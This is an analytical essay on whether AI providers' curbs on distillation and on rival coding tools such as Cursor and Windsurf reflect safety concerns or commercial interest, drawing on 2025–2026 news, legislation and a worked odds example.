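### The charge of hypocrisy

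Providers built their models partly from other people's work, often without permission, and now forbid others to build models from theirs. In a January 2025 essay, Vincent argued that providers are inconsistent if they claim a right to train on anything available but deny competitors the right to train on their models' outputs. He compared a provider that enforces such terms to a driver alone in a carpool lane who tries to arrest another lone driver. He knew of no major enforcement at the time, but thought national security concerns might change that.

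Anthropic faced this objection a year later, when it accused three Chinese companies of distillation. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online. Commentators recalled a dispute over Anthropic's alleged scraping of Reddit content, and authors had accused the company of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement is not a finding of guilt, but its size suggests that the complaint was serious.

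Distillation is also common. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it to acquire another laboratory's capabilities. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further, which they described openly in a paper. Microsoft (2026), however, reports that it trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model "without distillation from third-party models".

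The best-known American examples don't prove as much as critics suggest. Accounts differ on what Thinking Machines, a startup led by Mira Murati, did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Tom's Hardware cited a report that it had used Kimi and other models to generate early training data, which would be distillation. Sacks said that Thinking Machines and Cursor had trained Kimi itself further on their own data. Either way, Moonshot had published the weights for others to use, so neither company needed false accounts. And the accusations of 2026 came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so what Thinking Machines did has no bearing on whether those companies were consistent.

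In March 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that the team behind Google's chatbot Bard had used ChatGPT conversations shared on the website ShareGPT. Google denied training Bard on any such data. If the report was right, Google used OpenAI's outputs before complaining that others were copying its own, though it collected conversations that users had posted and did not open thousands of fraudulent accounts.

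Hypocrisy weakens the providers' standing to complain of unfairness, but it doesn't make the danger unreal. Someone who steals explosives from a quarry has little right to complain when another thief takes them, but the explosives are still just as dangerous. The safety claim depends on what a copied model can do and who can use it, and researchers can test that regardless of how Anthropic treated authors.

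The charge still has some bearing on motive, because it suggests that providers judge copying by whether they benefit from it. A company that can't convincingly call copying unfair has more reason to call it dangerous, though a company that sincerely feared the danger would do the same.

### The timing of disclosures

Critics also suspect that providers publicise distillation to win policies that help them. Anthropic is open about wanting new policies. In its February post, it called for rapid action by policymakers and companies, and Lichtenberg reports that it was urging Washington to tighten export controls on advanced chips. In June, it sent a letter with its accusations against Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a scheduled hearing on AI, according to The Standard. RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation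 attacks* (2026) adds that Anthropic used the letter to ask Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that laboratories could share information about distillers.

| 2026 | Disclosures by providers | Action by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| February 12–23 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accuse distillers | Washington is already debating tighter chip exports |
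| April 15–24 | none | House members introduce an anti-distillation bill; the White House promises a crackdown |
| June 10 | Anthropic accuses Alibaba in a letter to senators | the Senate Banking Committee has an AI hearing ahead |
| July 22–23 | none | officials accuse Moonshot and threaten sanctions |
| September 8–10 | Anthropic reports larger campaigns | security agencies accuse six Chinese companies |
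| October 12–22 | Anthropic reports success against distillers | House members introduce a bill on voluntary standards |
| November 16–19 | none | the Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips |

The sequence is weak evidence of motive. Writing to a committee just before a hearing is ordinary lobbying, and a company that sincerely feared distillation would choose the same moment. Anthropic also wrote only five days after the end of the campaign it described, so it doesn't seem to have held the news back. With this much activity in Washington, some coincidences are likely. If bills, hearings and export rules on Chinese AI came at random, two every thirty days on average, the chance that at least one would follow an arbitrary date within two weeks would be 1 − e^(−2 × 14/30), or about 61 percent.

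Officials sometimes acted before the companies did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, the day after the White House accused Moonshot. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other security agencies named six Chinese companies on September 8. Two days later, Anthropic published its own report, which put the Alibaba campaign at over 151 million exchanges, far more than the company had alleged in June. The agencies' alert supports the providers' account, though it may rely partly on the providers' data.

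Anthropic's emphasis in February is slightly better evidence that it wanted attention. The first company it named was DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, although DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thought such small samples were probably used to start up an internal model or run a small experiment. Anthropic could reply that DeepSeek's conduct deserved mention at any scale, and that it later detected more than 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

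Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public may also have influenced its decision to publicise the distillation campaigns. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead over Chinese companies. A government crackdown on distillers would reassure investors about that. But publicising the campaigns also shows investors that rivals can copy the product cheaply, which gives the company a reason not to exaggerate the problem before a share sale.

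The October announcement fits the critics' theory worst. If Anthropic wanted mainly to persuade Congress that only new laws could stop distillation, it had good reason not to publicise defences that had cut the theft of reasoning data by 90 percent or more. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Sacks took such defences as a sign that the government had less need to intervene. Anthropic also called on other American providers to adopt similar measures, arguing that distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

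### Where the measures stand

The limits on computing power have advanced furthest. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the November rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from training their best models on American chips in other countries. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three more measures to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

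| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies | in force since November 19 |
| AI Overwatch Act | bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months | part of the planned defence bill, not yet law |
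| Chip Security Act | require a way to track exported chips | part of the planned defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | restrict chipmaking equipment | part of the planned defence bill, not yet law |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | list foreign distillers and allow sanctions against them | past a House committee; not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | create voluntary standards against distillation | before a House committee since October |

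The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation most directly. FDD Action (2026) says it would create a public list of attackers and make them eligible for sanctions and for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) says the committee approved it on April 22, and The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* gives the vote as 43 to 0. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article from July, says the full House had passed it, but this is uncertain. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation.

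The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers only closed-source, American-owned models, according to its official title. This suits companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has an innocent explanation, because developers who publish their weights have already given everyone access to their models.

It is less clear whether limits on computing power are a proper answer to distillation. They don't stop anyone from sending questions to Claude, and a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to copy. But a distiller still needs chips to train its own model. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mainly affect the refinement of existing models in the near term, while limits on remote computing would greatly affect the training of new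 ones. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Anthropic therefore asked for a remedy that would slow its Chinese rivals much more broadly than a ban on distillation. That fits a commercial motive, but it also fits a fear of Chinese military AI, because that fear concerns what the models can do, not how their developers trained them. The measures' successes also don't show that Anthropic's disclosures worked. The chip bills had other supporters, and Eastland describes how Washington had turned against Nvidia, which had helped defeat a similar measure the year before.

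### Honest warnings from interested companies

Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do. A provider's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence before believing its claims. For hacking, government tests of Kimi K3 and the GLM models provide some of this evidence. Where the only evidence comes from the provider, as with the size of most distillation campaigns, its commercial interest is a stronger reason for doubt.

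Defenders also argue that a provider's revenue pays for safety work. If a provider spends 5 percent of its revenue on safety, protecting $1 billion in sales preserves $50 million for that work. But the provider may spend much of the other $950 million building more powerful models faster, so the public isn't necessarily safer on balance. The same argument could excuse almost any profitable restriction, including one on a harmless bookkeeping startup.

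Representative George Whitesides, who co-sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act, says that every month of keeping China from stealing American progress is a month to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The delay improves safety only if providers use it to build those safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one of the bill's sponsors also gave an economic reason, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

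The companies have also been open about their commercial concerns. In its February post, Anthropic complained that competitors could acquire its capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and it also warned of bioweapons and cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as worried about less safe imitations that could also undercut them on price. A company using safety purely as a cover would have little reason to mention costs and prices, so for distillation a mixed motive is much more plausible than a pretext. There is more reason to suspect a pretext when a provider justifies a restriction on rivals by safety alone, as Anthropic largely did when it limited Fable 5's help with AI development.

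## Whether large partners, rivals and small customers are treated alike

A provider that restricts customers for safety should treat similar dangers alike, whether the customer is a large partner, a rival or a lone developer. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions about several makers of programming tools whose situations were similar enough to compare.

### What consistency requires

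A provider is consistent about safety if customers with a similar chance of causing similar harm face similar restrictions. This can mean giving different customers different access. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use it, and Anthropic disabled the model for all users worldwide, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. That treated everyone equally, but a bakery using the model to answer its mail lost access along with anyone planning a cyberattack, even though the bakery posed far less risk.

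A large customer can be riskier than a small one even if both are equally honest. Suppose a startup and a large partner each have a 1 percent chance of passing all the model's answers they receive to a developer who will train a competing model on them. If the startup receives 1 million answers a month and the partner 1 billion, the expected number passed on is 10,000 for the startup and 10 million for the partner. Audits that cut the partner's chance to 0.1 percent would reduce its expected number to 1 million, still a hundred times the startup's. A provider worried only about distillation would want very strong protections before it gave the partner more freedom than the startup. A provider would also have to consider the partner's honest users, who would lose more in total from a cutoff than the startup's.

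### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its contract to supply models to Cursor. It was using the contract's change-of-control clause, which allowed it to leave only for a limited time after the purchase. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which it said was the maximum notice the contract provided. Until then, Cursor could keep the existing models but would get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next model.

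OpenAI gave three reasons. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now part of SpaceX, the company had broken its contract with OpenAI. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. Finally, it said that as its models became more capable, it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra according to those terms.

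The two past breaches are reasons for distrust, since a supplier can reasonably doubt a customer whose sister companies have broken their promises. But the breach Musk admitted was of a no-compete clause, not a harm rule. According to Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*, he testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models in training Grok. "Partly" could mean anything from a small experiment to a large part of the training data.

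According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Cursor might have made it easier to train Grok on OpenAI's answers again, because the tool generates a large, concentrated stream of them on writing, debugging and reviewing code. IDC also notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI was therefore acting on what SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, might do with Cursor's data.

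OpenAI didn't argue that distillation could give Grok new abilities without adequate safeguards, which could be dangerous. Nor did it claim that Grok was unsafe or that Cursor's users had asked for help with dangerous tasks. Its remark about Astra comes closest to a safety reason, since a more capable model can do more harm if misused. OpenAI also said that its custom contracts with large partners provide for "safety at scale". But using Astra "in accordance with our terms" means obeying the no-compete clause as well as the harm rules, so the remark about Astra could reflect concern about either competition or safety.

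OpenAI's plans for individual developers suggest that it wasn't worried about their requests. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify who pays for a request. Someone who wanted help with an attack could have sent the same request through the same editor. The exception makes more sense if OpenAI feared large-scale copying by SpaceX, because in IDC's view a direct contract with each developer could make misuse easier to attribute and the terms easier to enforce. The exception also fits a commercial motive, since OpenAI would have kept selling to the developers at standard prices while making a competitor's product less convenient.

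OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. Both are harnesses, the software that gives a model files and tools and manages its work on a task. IDC argued that OpenAI would give up the revenue from Cursor partly because removing a leading alternative would make Codex more important to developers who wanted OpenAI's strongest models.

The commercial gain may have been small, however. Cursor reportedly replied that OpenAI's models made up only about 5 percent of its usage. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) adds that every Cursor plan already included Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had released together in July. If OpenAI's share was that low, most customers could have carried on much as before. But the low share also weakens the distillation explanation, because SpaceX would have had fewer answers to copy.

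A personal feud might also have influenced OpenAI, and that would be neither a safety motive nor a competitive one. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, and a jury rejected the case earlier in the year because he had sued too late. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded to the notice by writing that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI about a solution. The State of AI reports that an OpenAI executive said trust was the deciding factor, but after years of litigation it is hard to know how much of OpenAI's distrust was resentment.

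### The December agreement

OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On November 12, it extended Cursor's access, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August.

The agreement includes stronger protections governing the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI also mentioned improvements to its own safeguards and technical progress by the two teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms or described the protections in detail.

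SpaceX's record was the same in December as in August, so the past breaches alone can't have been decisive. OpenAI must have thought that new protections, money or both could make up for them. If it feared distillation, it would naturally have asked for limits on what SpaceX could do with the outputs. It might have required SpaceX to keep stored answers away from the people who train Grok and to let an auditor check. A technical control that showed where the answers went would protect OpenAI better than another promise from a company it accused of breaking earlier ones.

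Commercial motives may also explain the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two suggestions from TechCrunch: OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, so it has little reason to abandon a popular programming tool, and SpaceX would like OpenAI to become a large customer of its data centres. As Clubic says, nothing confirms this account.

The August notice may have been partly a bargaining move. OpenAI had only a limited time to use the change-of-control clause, so it had to give notice to keep the option of leaving, even if it hoped for a better contract. The terms it obtained are therefore important evidence of its motives, though its stated concern could have been sincere even if it was bargaining. Strict controls on outputs would suggest that OpenAI was worried about distillation, whereas a higher price or cheap computing power would suggest that it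 used the breaches as leverage.

The reversal counts against the simplest competitive explanation, because a provider that mainly wanted to deprive a rival tool of good models would probably not have supplied it with Astra three months later. It also weakens IDC's September argument that OpenAI would sacrifice revenue to strengthen Codex. But the safety explanation, that OpenAI withheld Astra because it was too dangerous for a SpaceX product, depends on the assumption that the undisclosed protections are very good.

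### Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic has twice had to decide whether to keep supplying a programming tool that a rival was buying, and it made opposite decisions. In June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had received less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. Windsurf stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users, though they could still use them with their own API keys. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help make up for the lost access.

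In The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirms that the company cut Windsurf's access mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. He also cites limited computing power, but Anthropic didn't claim that Windsurf was dangerous. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) quotes Kaplan as wanting to favour customers who would be "sustainably" working with Anthropic in future. It also points out that, as far as was publicly known, Windsurf was still an independent company. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

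When SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, a developer of a competing model again acquired a tool that competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, but this time Anthropic kept supplying the tool. Hours after OpenAI announced its notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would increase the computing power that supports Claude in Cursor. Shah and Kalia don't report him explaining why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf.

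If distillation had been Anthropic's main concern, it had more reason to worry about Cursor than about Windsurf. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor, while OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf was only reported, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had used another provider's models in training. Anthropic had also acted against xAI. VentureBeat reports that in January 2026, xAI's staff found that Claude no longer responded to them in Cursor, which they had been using to speed up their development. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told them that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for "all its major competitors". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says Anthropic probably wanted to prevent distillation that would improve Grok's programming.

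Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX changed in May, when Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to the SpaceX share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

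IDC infers from the contrast with Windsurf that Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX materially influenced its decision, and that the computing power may matter more to Anthropic than its concern about competition. This is plausible, because SpaceX could respond to a cutoff by giving notice, which would leave Anthropic three months to replace the computing power. But SpaceX would then lose a customer that pays it $15 billion a year. IDC cites no statement by Anthropic that connects the two decisions.

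Several other differences could explain Anthropic's decision even if the data centre played no part. Semafor reports that Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers, so cutting it off would have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue. Anthropic also had more computing power in 2026, partly thanks to SpaceX. A provider with too little capacity has to turn some customers away, and a customer about to join a rival is an obvious choice, but a provider with enough capacity can keep serving that customer along with the others.

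Anthropic may also distinguish a rival's own engineers from the customers of a tool that the rival owns. The January block applied to xAI's staff, while other people could still use Claude in Cursor. This distinction would explain why Anthropic kept serving Cursor after the purchase, but not its decision about Windsurf. If Anthropic is worried about distillation, the distinction has a weakness, because a tool's owner may be able to collect its customers' conversations.

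The most plausible safety explanation is that Anthropic had better defences in 2026 than in 2025. By the time SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic had classifiers that flagged requests about distillation and frontier model development, which made it less dangerous to supply a risky customer. But these classifiers would not flag ordinary programming questions from Cursor's users, even if SpaceX later trained Grok on the answers.

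The comparison is good evidence that commercial interests influence how Anthropic treats tools that its rivals own. It doesn't show that Anthropic used safety as a pretext, because Kaplan openly gave commercial reasons. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the Fable 5 limits, which was that speeding up less careful developers is dangerous. Claude may speed up a company that develops Grok, through the programming tool that company owns, unless Anthropic still blocks the company's own staff.

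### American and Chinese distillers

Awesome Agents asks whether American courts will hold American and foreign companies to different standards on distillation. Providers have treated the two differently. OpenAI gave notice to Cursor about four months after Musk's testimony and then signed a new agreement with SpaceX. Providers that accused Chinese companies of distillation closed those companies' accounts and reported them to Congress. The main bills against distillation apply only to foreign companies.

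Some of this difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk. An American provider can write audits into its contract with SpaceX, and it can take SpaceX to arbitration or ask a court for an injunction. A contract protects a provider much less against a company that uses false names from a country the provider doesn't serve. Several of the accused Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, and no later ruling could undo that release. If the provider fears that a foreign army will use the model, no promise from the model's developer would help much.

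The regional limits are harder to justify, because they would exclude a Chinese developer that kept its weights private and sold only to hospitals, even though it might pose no more danger than a careless American one. The scale of the conduct also can't be compared, because Musk said only "partly" and gave no figure, while Anthropic first attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's campaign.

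### Permission by contract

Large partners can sometimes get permission for what the standard terms forbid. Cursor is the clearest confirmed example. It competes with Claude Code and has its own models, and Anthropic's standard no-compete clause requires express approval to build a competing product with Claude. Anthropic knows what Cursor sells and has promised it more computing power, so Anthropic must have either given its approval or decided not to enforce the clause.

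Google's API terms forbid customers from using its services to develop competing models, but Apple reportedly has a contractual right to distil Gemini. If the report is correct, Google let Apple do something that its standard terms forbid a startup to do. This could still be consistent, because the danger of distillation depends on what happens to the resulting model. A contract could require Apple to test that model, protect its weights and delete Gemini's answers after training.

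If a small company could buy the same right under the same conditions, the difference in treatment would come from the conditions, which can reduce danger. If Google refused to sell it the right however strict the conditions were, or charged a price only a very large company could pay, a commercial explanation would be more likely.

A provider might have an honest reason to refuse small applicants. Suppose it costs $500,000 to examine a licensee's security and test its model. The provider can recover that from a contract worth $50 million but not from one worth $100,000. It would then license only large companies even if it cared only about safety. It could reduce the unfairness by accepting an independent auditor's report, which a small company could also show to other providers.

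Custom contracts also make consistency difficult to check. OpenAI says it typically uses them for large partners, to ensure that they comply with its terms and that the product is safe at scale. These are legitimate purposes, but the contracts are private, so outsiders can't compare the terms that bind SpaceX with the published ones that bind a startup.

### Notice and bargaining power

A customer that loses access has to find another model, rewrite its instructions and test its product again. If a small company needs 30 days for this, five days' notice may leave its product out of service for 25 days, while 76 days' notice would give it time to switch without an interruption.

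| Arrangement | Notice before access ends |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's use of SpaceX's data centres | 90 days, from either side |
| OpenAI's supply of models to Cursor | 76 days |
| Anthropic's standard business terms | 30 days to end the contract without alleging a breach; a suspension can come sooner |
| Anthropic's supply of models to Windsurf, 2025 | less than five days, according to Windsurf |

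Valuable customers aren't guaranteed generous notice. Windsurf didn't get it, even though OpenAI was reportedly ready to pay $3 billion for the company. Cursor, by contrast, had a contract that set the terms of a departure in advance. Negotiating such a contract takes lawyers and something the provider wants, so small customers usually accept the standard terms.

Developers who use a provider's models through someone else's product have even less protection. The Next Web observes that Cursor's users in Europe depended on a notice period in a contract they had never seen. Since September 2025, European rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, but the rules don't help a customer whose provider withdraws service. It is also unsettled whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under these rules.

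Small customers have particular trouble with no-compete clauses because the meaning of "competing" can change after they sign up. A two-person company might use Claude to build a tool for reviewing leases while Anthropic sells nothing similar. When Anthropic launches its own legal tools, the company becomes a competitor without changing anything. A large partner can ask for written approval or a definition in its contract. The two-person company can also write to Anthropic, but a refusal would leave it worse off than not asking, so it will probably keep quiet.

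This uncertainty discourages people even if the provider never enforces the clause. Investors may hesitate to fund a product that its supplier could shut down on thirty days' notice. The provider then gets some of the benefit of a ban without announcing or explaining one. It may not want that benefit, and it could give up most of it by publishing a list of the products it considers competitors.

### False flags and charges

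Mistakes by classifiers fall heavily on a few customers. Anthropic estimates that its defences against distillation wrongly flag less than 0.1 percent of legitimate use, but some customers could still be severely affected. Suppose one customer in 200 does honest work that resembles distillation, such as collecting examples of a model's reasoning to study how it makes mistakes, and the classifier flags a fifth of each of those customers' requests. If all customers send equal numbers of requests and the classifier flags nobody else, the overall rate is 0.1 percent.

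This customer would look like a repeat offender to the provider, and Anthropic might bill it for the blocked requests. If it sent 50,000 requests a month at four cents each and 10,000 were blocked, it would pay $400 for the blocked ones. The interruption to its work would probably cost more.

Charging for blocked requests makes sense because a distiller could otherwise try thousands of wordings for free until one gets through. But a charge of $400 a month matters to a student and would hardly trouble a well-funded laboratory. Anthropic could keep the deterrent and spare honest customers by refunding the charge when a reviewer finds that the flag was wrong. A large partner can negotiate a similar arrangement, along with a named person to call. A small customer without such a right depends on the ordinary appeal process.

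Safeguards that apply to everyone can still burden some customers more than others. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data from Fable 5 for 30 days. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* says that sudden changes of this kind have made developers wonder how stable it is to build on any one provider's models. Keeping records helps a provider investigate misuse that a classifier missed, but a small firm that has promised its clients to delete their data immediately would have to give up the model or renegotiate with every client.

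### Blocks on third-party coding tools

Anthropic's best-documented action against small developers was about pricing. Subscribers can use Claude Code for a flat monthly fee, while developers who connect their own software through the API pay per token. Some third-party tools, including OpenCode, identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so their users could run Claude for the flat fee. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked these tools from its subscriptions, according to *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Claude Access, Cuts Competitor API Keys* (2026). Users had been running automated agents, programs that work for long periods without supervision, on $200-a-month subscriptions.

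Nothing in that account suggests that Anthropic accused the tools' users of anything dangerous. The company's new safeguards targeted software that misidentified itself, and it pushed heavy users towards paying by the token. A user who wanted to write malware could still do so just as easily through the API, but would pay more.

A company is entitled to stop people from getting an expensive service under a false name. A flat fee works only if most subscribers use far less than the heaviest ones, and agents that run all night can quickly make that untrue. The Pragmatic Engineer asks whether a shortage of computing capacity had made Anthropic hostile to developers, which would be a commercial motive but not a wish to damage competitors.

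The block still gave Claude Code an advantage. Suppose a developer's agents use tokens worth $1,000 a month at API prices. The developer pays $200 to run them in Claude Code and $1,000 to run them in OpenCode, so OpenCode has to be worth $800 a month more to that developer. Anthropic could have removed the advantage by selling a flat subscription for third-party tools, with usage capped so that the fee covered its costs. Its choice not to is consistent with favoring its own product, though Anthropic may also find usage easier to predict in software it controls.

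### The cases compared

Providers alleged a specific danger when they acted against Chinese distillers and when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with AI development. In their disputes with American makers of programming tools, providers mostly cited trust, competition or price. Those disputes therefore provide little evidence about whether providers invent dangers, but they show how much a provider's treatment of a rival can depend on what the rival supplies or pays.

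| Target and provider | Stated or reported reason | Danger alleged | Rivalry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, Anthropic, June 2025 | reported purchase by OpenAI; scarce computing power | none | competed with Claude Code; OpenAI was the expected owner | lost nearly all direct access; users' own API keys still worked |
| xAI's staff, Anthropic, January 2026 | a policy for major competitors | none reported | develops Grok | lost Claude in Cursor |
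| OpenCode and similar tools, Anthropic, January 2026 | false identity; flat-rate pricing | none reported | alternatives to Claude Code | lost subscription access; could pay by the token |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic, February 2026 | unauthorised distillation | copies without safeguards; military use | develop competing models | account bans and public accusations |
| Developers of frontier models, Anthropic, June 2026 | risk of speeding up less careful developers | powerful systems without adequate safeguards | includes Anthropic's closest rivals | secret limits, then a visible fallback or refusal |
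| Cursor under SpaceX, OpenAI, August 2026 | past breaches; accountability for Astra | only in general terms | competes with Codex; owner develops Grok | notice, an extension, then a new agreement that includes Astra |
| Cursor under SpaceX, Anthropic, August 2026 | none reported | none | competes with Claude Code; owner develops Grok | continued access and a promise of more computing power |

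## What evidence could separate the motives

A fact favours one motive over another only if it was more likely under that motive, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Anthropic's decision to keep supplying Cursor doesn't show which motive it had, because we would expect the same decision if it feared losing SpaceX's data centre, wanted to keep a large customer, or was confident in better defences against distillation.

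### A worked example with odds

An observer who knows nothing about a provider might begin at even odds between a purely competitive motive and a pure safety motive. With each new fact, the observer multiplies the odds for advantage by

P(fact | advantage) ÷ P(fact | safety),

which is the probability of the fact if the provider seeks advantage, divided by its probability if the provider seeks safety. The probabilities in this table are invented.

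| What the observer learns | If the motive is advantage | If the motive is safety | Odds for advantage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider banned a dangerous rival | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| It banned a harmless rival | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 to 1 |
| It imposed an equal ban on a dangerous customer that is not a rival | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.25 to 1 |

Odds of 2.25 to 1 make a competitive motive about 69 percent likely. The ban on the dangerous rival doesn't change the odds. The ban on the harmless rival changes them most. It would change them more if a provider seeking advantage banned every rival, but such a provider would keep those that pay too much to lose. The ban on the dangerous non-rival favours a safety motive, but not overwhelmingly, because a provider seeking advantage also wants to avoid lawsuits.

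The result depends heavily on the estimates. If a careful provider often can't tell harmless rivals from dangerous ones and would ban three in ten of the harmless ones, the ban on the harmless rival only doubles the odds of a competitive motive. The final odds are 0.75 to 1, or about 43 percent. Two people who accept the same facts could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well the provider can recognise danger.

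The multiplication also assumes that the facts are independent once we know the motive. If one faulty classifier flagged two harmless startups on the same day, an observer who counted both bans in full would get odds of 36 to 1 from a single mistake.

A larger problem is that the example leaves out a mixed motive. Consider a provider that has both motives and acts if either applies. It might ban the dangerous rival with probability 0.9, the harmless rival with probability 0.6 and the dangerous non-rival with probability 0.8. If all three kinds of provider were equally likely at the start, the same three bans give:

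| Motive | Probability of all three bans | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 | 11% |
| Advantage only | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 | 24% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 | 65% |

Advantage alone is still 2.25 times as likely as safety alone, but a mix of the two is now more likely than either. An observer who considered only the pure motives would have called this provider self-interested and missed its concern for safety.

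A provider's restraint towards a rival is also evidence of its motive. In the example, a provider seeking advantage leaves a harmless rival alone with probability 0.4, while a safety-minded provider does so with probability 0.9. An observer who learned of such restraint should therefore more than double the odds they give to the safety motive. But nobody announces this restraint, so public evidence consists mostly of bans, which makes providers look more hostile to rivals than they may be.

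### Comparable customers

The most direct evidence would be how a provider treats two customers that pose the same danger when only one of them competes with it. Windsurf and Cursor seem close to such a pair, but they differed in revenue, timing and what their new owners could offer Anthropic. Because rivals were buying both companies, comparing them gives better evidence about bargaining power than about whether rivalry makes a provider stricter.

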